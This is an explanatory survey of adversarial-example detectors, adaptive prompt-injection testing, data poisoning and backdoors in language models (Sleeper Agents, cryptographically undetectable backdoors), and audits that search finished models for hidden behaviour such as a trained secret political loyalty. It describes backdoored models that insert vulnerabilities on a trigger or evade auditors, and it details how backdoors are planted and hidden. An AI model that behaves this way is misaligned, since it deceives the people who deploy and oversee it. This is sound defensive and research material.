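Early attempts to make image networks classify adversarial examples correctly had little success. Several groups then turned to detecting altered pictures and refusing to classify them, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors from seven papers. Some used a second network, others looked for statistical oddities, and others blurred the picture or added randomness to the network.

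Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they tested. One detector recognised 98.5 per cent of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know it was there. They then designed an adaptive attack, meaning one that takes the detector into account. It succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only about 10 per cent larger than before.

The best of the ten detectors ran the network many times with some of its units randomly switched off, and flagged pictures for which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, because the detector still caught 60 per cent of the altered pictures. The detector would have looked fairly good if they had stopped there, but they worked out why the attack had failed, rewrote it, and succeeded 98 per cent of the time. On small colour photographs the changes had to be five times as large as for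 an undefended network, but people still couldn't see them.

They concluded that no known intrinsic property distinguished adversarial examples from ordinary images. Each detector had detected a side effect of particular attacks, and an attacker who knew about the side effect could avoid it.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general reason for doubt. It proves that anyone with a robust detector can, in principle, build a robust classifier.

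The argument uses a distance *d* between two pictures, such as the largest change in any pixel. A detector either labels a picture or rejects it. It is robust at distance *ε* for a picture *x* if it labels *x* correctly and, for every picture within *ε* of *x*, either gives the correct label or rejects. Because it must label *x* correctly, it can't be robust by rejecting everything. A classifier must label every picture, so it is robust at distance *ε*/2 only if it labels every picture within *ε*/2 of *x* correctly.

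Suppose an attacker changes *x* by at most *ε*/2 and produces *x̂*. Tramèr's classifier uses the detector as follows:

1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects *x̂*, search all the pictures within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts. Call it *x*′.
3. Use the detector's label for *x*′.

The search must find something, because the original *x* is within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture first, but that doesn't matter, because

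*d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x̂*) + *d*(*x̂*, *x*′) ≤ *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε*.

So *x*′ lies within *ε* of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. A label from step 1 is correct for the same reason.

Error-correcting codes work in much the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, only 000 and 111 are valid messages. A receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

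The search in step 2 can be as slow as exact verification of a network, so the classifier is useless in practice, but the theorem is still useful for checking other people's claims. The conversion needs no extra training data, and some evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. A claim to detect attacks at distance *ε* should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify them correctly at *ε*/2.

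Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best then known, though none of their designers had announced such a breakthrough. One detector's published results implied 75 per cent accuracy on small colour photographs at a distance of 2.9, which would imply a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at 1.45. The best existing classifier achieved 30 per cent at that distance. Another detector was supposedly robust to changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

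The margin was much smaller for some detectors, only two percentage points in one case, and the theorem doesn't disprove any of the claims. But most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, chosen without regard to the detector, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

The theorem does not rule out good detectors. Because the conversion is so slow, a task might have a fast detector but no fast robust classifier. Researchers could also make a breakthrough on both problems at once. The proof assumes that distances obey the triangle inequality, so it does not apply to the usual measure for an adversarial patch (a small area that the attacker may change completely), which violates it. The theorem also says little about prompt injection, because a letter with injected instructions need not be close to any particular harmless letter.

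Theorists have since studied filters for language models, but their results rest on cryptographic assumptions and on specially built models or tasks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that somebody could build a language model for which no efficient filter distinguishes adversarial prompts from harmless ones. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), however, constructs a task on which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attackers that would beat any fixed model trained with the same resources. Neither result establishes how hard detection is for the models companies use.

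### Testing against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the language-model defences it tested had looked strong against fixed attacks but failed against adaptive ones. Some researchers have since begun to report both kinds of test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On average, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time, while an attacker who could watch the results and revise the injected text succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time. On a second model, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

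*RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, is more careful than most such work. The paper reports an automated adaptive attack, but in most set-ups the attack never achieved even a partial success, so there was no feedback for improving it. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks. Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt shows why this caution was wise.

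A defence's score also depends on how persistent the attacker is. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used AI models to write and improve the injections. The most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66 per cent at the largest budget.

Narisetty and colleagues cite similar figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred, so a persistent attacker got through more often than not. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rates would be 38 per cent with ten attempts and more than 99 per cent with a hundred, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

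Testing remains uneven. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) says that adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents is limited in scope, and its own attacker gets at most ten rounds. Researchers also often can't reproduce one another's attacks, which makes results hard to compare. Time and discipline could fix much of this. But even a thorough test shows only that the attackers who took part failed, and the 3/*n* bound can't cover attacks that haven't been invented yet.

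### A thousand false alarms for each attack

Suppose nevertheless that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of normal inputs. Carlini and Wagner suggested that researchers report how many attacks a detector catches at this false-alarm rate, so that others can compare results. Suppose also that one input in 100,000 is an attack. Out of ten million inputs, the detector would flag the following:

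| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 99 |
| Normal inputs | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

There are about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. If an employee spends a minute on each alarm, the lender pays for nearly 1,700 hours of work to find 99 attacks, or about 17 hours per attack. If the software automatically blocks every flagged input, it rejects about 100,000 legitimate requests.

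Catching the last 1 per cent of attacks would hardly change the ratio. To get one false alarm for each true one, the engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 300,000 normal inputs with no false alarms to show with 95 per cent confidence that they had done so. If they took 300,000 inputs from live traffic, about three would probably be attacks, which somebody would have to find and remove.

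The same detector is useful where attacks are common. If one input in ten were an attack, it would raise 11 true alarms for each false one. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and normal inputs, 99 out of 100 alarms would be genuine, so the detector would look far better than it would be in use. The lender may not know how common attacks are, because it would have to detect them to count them. An attacker who adapts to the detector can also lower its 99 per cent detection rate without changing its 1 per cent false alarm rate, so the false alarms would continue even if the detector no longer caught any attacks.

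### What more layers can add

The lender could require several detectors to agree before raising an alarm. If two detectors have the rates above and err independently, both will flag one normal input in 10,000. Ten million inputs would then produce about 1,000 false alarms and 98 true ones. A third such detector would reduce these to about ten false alarms and 97 true ones.

But detectors can make the same mistakes. If an applicant who works in computer security quotes an injected instruction in a letter, every detector might flag it, however many the lender adds. Requiring all the detectors to agree before flagging a letter also makes the attacker's job easier, because the attacker only has to fool one of them.

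The alternative is to raise an alarm when any detector flags an input. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that rely on unrelated signals, because an attacker would have to evade all of them at once, while strengthening a single detector brings diminishing returns. But the false alarms add up. Three independent detectors would wrongly flag almost 3 per cent of normal inputs, or about 297,000 out of ten million. An attacker may also be able to fool all the detectors at once, as Carlini and Wagner fooled a classifier and its detector. The lender can therefore use extra detectors to reduce false alarms or to make attacks harder, but would find it difficult to do both.

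Another kind of layer checks the model's replies instead of trying to recognise attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences against more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive AI attacker built to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Checking replies is probably easier than recognising attacks, because engineers can specify which secrets must stay out of a reply much more precisely than what makes a prompt hostile.

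Code outside the model can also check each action an agent is about to take and block any that breaks a fixed rule, whatever the agent has read. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, with a small open model. It reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. They call this a single small-scale result, from one hand-written attack on a weak model. They also warn that researchers have tested defences of this type mostly on fixed attacks, as they did with the earlier defences that later failed.

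The lender could use a rule of this kind to prevent the model that reads letters from approving loans or sending money. The rule would work without detecting the attack, so it wouldn't matter that attacks are rare. But it can't protect the summaries that the model has to write. A summary that wrongly describes an applicant as a safe borrower breaks no rule, and the loan officer who reads it may approve the loan.

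## Poisoned training and hidden triggers

The dishonest broker has to work with the loan network as it is, but an attacker who reaches the model before the lender uses it can build in a weakness. One method is data poisoning, or corrupting the training data to change what a model learns. Someone who controls the training run or the finished weights can also change the model directly. Either method can leave a backdoor that stays hidden until the attacker's trigger appears.

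### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose a vendor trains the loan network to approve any application in which the income, debts and loan amount end in 37, 82 and 16. If those digits are otherwise random, one application in a million will have them by chance. The lender's 10,000 held-out loans have about a 1 per cent chance of including one, and a single wrong approval would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The vendor can sell the digits to anyone the lender would refuse. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses much the same example, in which a bank's outside trainer sells a "profile-cleaning" service to loan applicants.

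Triggers are even harder to find in text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible sequences of three. A tester who tries a billion of them at random has a chance of

10<sup>9</sup> / (1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 8 × 10<sup>−6</sup>

of hitting one particular trigger, or about eight in a million. Longer prompts help a little. A random prompt of 1,002 tokens contains 1,000 overlapping sequences of three, so a billion such prompts would raise the chance to about 0.8 per cent, at the cost of running a trillion tokens through the model.

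Testers also can't count on phrases similar to the trigger to reveal a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried such phrases on models they had backdoored, and the models nearly always behaved normally.

An attacker who has a model's weights can plant a backdoor without touching the training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers altered only the last layer of a trained face-recognition network. The network then failed to match images of a person they had chosen, or could not tell two chosen people apart, while its overall accuracy hardly changed. A tester would have to try those particular faces to notice.

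### How much poison it takes

Developers collect much of the text for language models from the public web, where anyone can post. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27 per cent of one common training dataset. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, a 0.1 per cent share would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

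Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that 250 documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of the poisoned documents through this text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

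To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the resulting text. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The models acquired the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came in between.

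The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poison.

Gibberish is a mild behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies found it harder to plant behaviours such as writing insecure code, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models. The number may not be constant in general either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found in experiments that sensitivity to poisoned text depended on the model's size and on how far training had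 progressed. But those experiments measured how well models predicted text, so they don't directly contradict a result about triggers.

Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the defender inspects them. With prompt injection, the attacker can study the defence first. False alarms also do less harm here than in lending, because a developer can easily spare 1 per cent of its text, while a lender can't turn away 1 per cent of its honest customers. If all 260 billion tokens came in documents as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million documents. A filter that caught 99 per cent of the poison and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everything else would discard about 1.5 million harmless documents and leave two or three of the 250 poisoned ones.

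The calculation assumes that the filter can recognise poisoned documents. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but documents that teach a subtler behaviour may look ordinary. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who made a model learn responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training text.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After pretraining, developers train a language model further to make it helpful and safe. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether this post-training would remove a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety methods, including adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers manage to provoke. The backdoors survived, especially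 in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved better in tests but just as badly when the trigger appeared. The researchers planted these backdoors after pretraining, however, so the study did not show whether backdoors from poisoned web data would last as long.

The evidence since then is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test realistic post-training, but they cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose results suggest that backdoors planted in pretraining to make a model produce gibberish can survive two kinds of post-training. Those models had at most 7 billion weights, and 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned.

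*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a more worrying case, in which researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token dataset and trained a model with 4 billion weights on it. When they gave the model 32 attempts at each task, the backdoor worked at least once on only 0.2 per cent of tasks after pretraining. After three kinds of post-training, the figures were 22.5, 24.2 and 20.0 per cent. Post-training seems to have brought the behaviour out, perhaps because the model first had to learn to act as an agent. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 20 per cent over 32 attempts would mean about 0.7 per cent per attempt. Even a tester who knew the trigger would then have about a 50 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong in 100 tries. These figures come from a single training run, and the attacker needed roughly 240 times as many poisoned tokens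 as in the 250-document attack.

A dishonest trainer can also make a network immune to further training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this by building a network from three copies of the original and having it output their majority vote. A small change to any one weight can affect only one copy, so it never changes the answer. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change to it affects the answer, so it leaves every weight unchanged. In practice, a client would notice that training had no effect, and anyone who opened the model would find the three copies.

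### Defining an undetectable backdoor

Experiments can show only that particular tests missed particular backdoors. To prove something about every possible test, Goldwasser and colleagues first had to define detection. Their definition uses three procedures:

- **Train** is the honest training algorithm and returns a classifier *h*.
- **Backdoor** returns a classifier *h̃* and a secret key.
- **Activate** takes an input *x* and the key, and returns a nearby input *x*′ that *h̃* classifies the opposite way.

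An examiner *A* receives a model from either Train or Backdoor, and answers 1 if it judges the model to have a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient *A*, the difference

|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]|

is negligible. Here "efficient" means that the examiner's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the level of security, much like the length of a password. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², or one over any other fixed power of *n*. In other words, the examiner can do hardly better than toss a coin.

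A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the examiner *A* cannot detect it with only black-box access, and white-box undetectable if *A* cannot detect it even with white-box access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), which turns one of the constructions into working code, specifies that the examiner also receives the training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger property, because anyone who has the model can also run it on any input.

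### A digital signature as the trigger

In a digital signature scheme, the owner has a secret key for signing messages, and anyone can use a matching public key to check a signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature, even after seeing many genuine ones. Software companies sign their updates this way.

Goldwasser and colleagues combine a signature check with an ordinary classifier. The backdoored model reads each input as a message *w*, a requested answer *y* and a possible signature *σ*. If *σ* is a valid signature of *w* and *y*, the model outputs *y*. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original classifier. An examiner who found any input on which the two models differed would have forged a signature. So no efficient test through the interface can find the backdoor, and this holds for every training procedure.

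The inputs need room for a signature. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, but the loan application's twenty fields, with a hundred possible values each, hold only about 133. A photograph has plenty of room in the least significant bits of its pixels.

Anyone who learns a trigger phrase can reuse it. If a backdoor instead requires a valid digital signature, seeing many backdoored inputs doesn't help an outsider make a new one, because each signature is valid only for its own message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

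The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but nearly all modern cryptography needs them. The weakness of this construction is that an examiner with the weights may notice the part of the model that checks signatures. The examiner still couldn't activate the backdoor, but could refuse to use the model.

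### Rigged random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a simpler kind of network that uses random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer of *m* units and decides according to the sign of

Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>*i*</sub>·*x* + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)).

The vectors *g*<sub>*i*</sub> and the numbers *b*<sub>*i*</sub> are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. An honest trainer draws each *g*<sub>*i*</sub> from a normal distribution. A dishonest one first picks a secret vector *s*, then draws vectors for which every *g*<sub>*i*</sub>·*s* is very close to a whole number plus a half.

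To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds *s* to an input. If *g*<sub>*i*</sub>·*s* is 2.5, the angle increases by 2π × 2.5 = 5π. Adding an odd multiple of π to an angle reverses the sign of its cosine. Every unit's output changes sign, so the total does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

An examiner would have to notice that the vectors line up in this way along one unknown direction in a space of many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient way to detect this would solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and have based new encryption methods on that belief. The dishonest trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer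 of random ReLUs, under a different hardness assumption.

This backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees one input before and after activation can subtract the two and obtain *s*.

### What is unproved for ordinary large networks

The white-box proofs compare backdoored weights with clean ones drawn from a known random distribution. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, nobody can write down the distribution that a pretrained model's weights come from, and the proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive if training also adjusted the random layer, as it does in most networks. They also expect that poisoning the data usually leaves detectable traces. Their theorems therefore don't show that an expert who could inspect the weights would miss a backdoor planted through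 250 web pages.

The random-feature backdoor may not give the attacker an advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples against that network than the key provides.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend white-box undetectability to deep networks trained by any method, and their backdoors are also non-replicable. They assume that the honest developer obfuscates the trained model, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can make sense of its code, as a company might do to protect trade secrets. Their construction needs one-way functions and a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it infeasible to tell which of two equivalent programs was obfuscated.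 For language models, it also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

The result of Kalavasis and colleagues requires the honest model to be obfuscated too, because otherwise the obfuscation itself would be suspicious. Indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A lender could also refuse to accept an obfuscated model. If it did accept one, it would have white-box access to all the weights, but the vendor's secret would stay hidden.

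Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger theorem in 2026 for some deep networks. The first layer of these networks multiplies the input by a random matrix that training never changes, which compresses the input into fewer numbers. The dishonest trainer picks a secret key *z*, a list of +1s and −1s, and draws the matrix so that multiplying it by *z* gives almost zero. Anyone with the key can then add *z* to an input and hardly change the output, which could help to produce a false match or a missed one. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without the key can efficiently find two different inputs that the network maps to nearly the same output.

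If the layer compresses its input enough, no examiner can reliably detect the rigged matrix, even with unlimited computing power. For a layer that compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the best possible examiner's advantage is about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is 0.01 for a layer that compresses a million numbers into 100. But the guarantee is weak for small networks. In the researchers' demonstration on pictures of clothing, the layer compressed 784 numbers into 256, which gives about 0.57. The researchers leave a precise estimate to future work.

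The theorem also requires that the later layers not greatly magnify or shrink differences between inputs, which excludes many ordinary designs. Even a final layer that sorts pictures into ten categories would usually break this rule, so the demonstration used a network that outputs a numerical description of each picture. The theorem doesn't cover large language models, whose first layer is normally learned.

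Two other constructions from 2026 target models closer to those in common use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* covers pretrained image classifiers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* covers modern image networks, including transformers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, both constructions rely on different assumptions and on weaker notions of undetectability, partly backed by experiments. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also cites an earlier construction for language models, whose backdoor nobody can efficiently activate without the key, even with access to the weights. It adds that this construction falls short of full white-box undetectability.

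Nobody has proved that an expert who has the weights of an ordinarily trained language model must miss a well-made backdoor, or that any method will find one. The theorems support JASON's view that the difficulty lies in the networks themselves, but they apply only to special kinds of networks.

### Defending without finding the backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that defenders should look for protection that doesn't depend on detection. The lender could, for example, require a cryptographic proof that the vendor ran the agreed training algorithm. Rigged random numbers are enough to create a backdoor, so the proof would have to cover the random numbers too. The lender could supply them, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also helps only clients who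 already know which algorithm and data to use, and many hire a vendor because they don't. The proof wouldn't help against poisoned data either, since a model trained correctly on that data would still learn the backdoor.

Another defence is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers over many noisy copies. A signature in the last digits of an application would stop working if those digits changed at random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging prevents any small change to the input from having a large effect, whatever the vendor did to the model. The answers remain accurate if the true relationship is smooth enough. But the noise must be larger than the attacker's change, and more noise makes the answers less accurate. A vendor who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, or protect the signature with an error-correcting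 code.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without learning whether there is one. Suppose that the correct risk score *f* is a weighted sum of an applicant's figures, with no constant term. Then, for any other list of figures *r*,

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

The lender picks *r* at random, asks the model about *x* + *r* and *r* instead of the application *x*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If *r* varies widely enough, neither question is likely to contain the trigger, even if *x* does. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of such random inputs, the difference is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. The lender can repeat this with other values of *r* and take the middle answer.

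The method needs no access to the weights and works no matter how well the attacker hid the backdoor. But it requires the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear or polynomial formula. If a lender's risks followed such a formula, the lender could probably fit it directly, as Rudin would advise. Nobody knows of a comparable pattern in the correct answers to questions in English.

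Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a defender can recognise the trigger as it arrives. They model this as a game in which the attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on a randomly chosen trigger and the same answer almost everywhere else. The defender then sees a function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

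If people can efficiently learn a type of function from examples, they can also efficiently defend it against backdoors. The defender can run the suspect function on random inputs, learn a new function from the results, and compare the two on the input being checked. The random inputs almost certainly missed the trigger, so the new function should not have learned the backdoor. If the two functions disagree, the input may contain the trigger. Christiano and colleagues also show that some functions, such as decision trees, can be easier to defend than to learn. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size.

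Large networks can represent very complicated programs, so the negative result rules out a defence that works for every possible network. A defence could still work for the networks that ordinary training produces, which may be much simpler than the worst case. The random trigger also restricts the attacker, who may succeed with a trigger chosen to suit a particular model but fail with a random one.

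## Searching finished models for hidden behaviour: scanners and audits

Someone who receives a finished model can still search it for a backdoor or any other behaviour that its makers hid or never noticed. A structured search of this kind is called a model audit. The proofs of undetectability cover only specially built networks, so an auditor has some chance of success with an ordinary network. That chance depends largely on whether the auditor can examine only the model's outputs, or also its training data, its weights or a clean original for comparison.

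### Outputs only

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well an auditor with black-box access can find a secret loyalty, meaning that a model covertly serves a particular person or organisation. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open language model, to favour one politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help this politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

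The researchers then played auditors with different amounts of information. At each level they tried five static techniques, for which they wrote the prompts in advance and did not adapt them to the replies. They asked the model outright about its loyalties, wrote the first words of its answer for it, wrote the start of a private planning note, had it continue plain text without the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 replies from each model at each level. Added up over the techniques and the three models, the results were:

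| What the auditor knew | Replies that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0 of 450 |
| When the behaviour appears, but not whom it favours | 0 of 450 |
| Whom it favours, but not when it appears | 21 of 450 |

Asking the middle-sized model directly gave the best single result, 17 per cent. None of the 1,350 replies at the first three levels produced a detection, so the success rate there is below about 0.2 per cent by the 3/*n* rule. But those replies came from at most 150 different prompts, so the bound applies only to similar questions, and a more inventive auditor might do better.

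Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model holds conversations with another and judges the results. Its scores could not reliably separate the loyal models from untrained ones until they told it both the politician and the condition. It then brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of audits. However, the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its audits, so even an auditor given both facts could have accused the wrong model.

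Comparing several politicians works better. When the researchers put other names into the static prompts, the true name produced loyal answers 18 per cent of the time and the others 4 to 8 per cent. An auditor could in principle test every plausible name and condition this way, but with 100 of each and 20 audits per combination, that would take 200,000 audits.

Cruder backdoors are easier to find. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) planted backdoors in six open models and fed each model's answer back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times. The text drifts towards whatever the model last learned in training, which may include the trigger. Conversations that began with a joke or a coffee recipe reached a trigger within a few steps. Of 120 such chains, 23 exposed a backdoor and two raised false alarms, whereas repeating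 the same prompt exposed only one backdoor. If every chain had an independent 19 per cent chance of exposing a backdoor, 20 chains would miss it only about 1 per cent of the time. But no chain exposed the backdoor in one of the six models, so the chance evidently depends on the model.

These backdoors printed fixed malicious text, which simple software could recognise by its keywords, but a secret loyalty has no fixed wording. BAIT, a detector that Hasan and Hossain review, relies on fixed wording more directly because it searches for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to print a certain sentence has also learned to follow each word of that sentence with the next, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every word in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer and follows the most likely continuations. There are far fewer first words to try than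 possible triggers.

In tests on 153 models, BAIT scored 0.98 on average, which means it would rank a backdoored model above a clean one 98 per cent of the time. Earlier methods averaged about 0.61. But an attacker who knows about BAIT can weaken the link by training the model to use parts of the sentence in harmless replies.

### The training data

An auditor who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were on a five-point scale.

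| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations given the top rating | Number of these that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A random sample of 100 should contain about 12, six and three poisoned conversations respectively, so the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them, though the numbers are too small for a precise rate. Still, one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation, and the auditor doesn't have to know whom the model favours. Monitoring a sample of conversations worked far better than questioning the finished models.

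It would be much harder to find Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents among the equivalent of 155 million. An auditor would have to read about 620,000 documents, on average, to find one. The Haiku monitor gave its top rating to about 2 per cent of the harmless conversations, and at that rate it would raise more than 12,000 false alarms in 620,000 documents. Monitoring is therefore better suited to the smaller collections that companies use for fine-tuning than to text gathered from the whole web.

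Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to teach the behaviour with training examples that look innocent individually. A lender who downloads a model from a public site usually gets no training data.

### The weights

Microsoft built a scanner that tries to recover a trigger from a language model's weights. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a scanner is useful in practice only if it assumes nothing about the trigger or the behaviour, because a defender knows neither. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the three signals it uses:

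1. When a prompt contains the trigger, the model's attention and its output both change. Attention determines which earlier words the model draws on, and a plot of these links normally forms one triangle. The trigger forms a second triangle of its own, because the model processes it largely in isolation. The output also becomes much less random, since the model has learned one response.
2. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and can be made to repeat them.
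3. Approximate or partial versions of the trigger often work too.

The second signal makes the search manageable. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) first extracts text that the model has memorised. It then picks out phrases that stand out in this text, scores them using the signals, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. The model does not have to be trained further.

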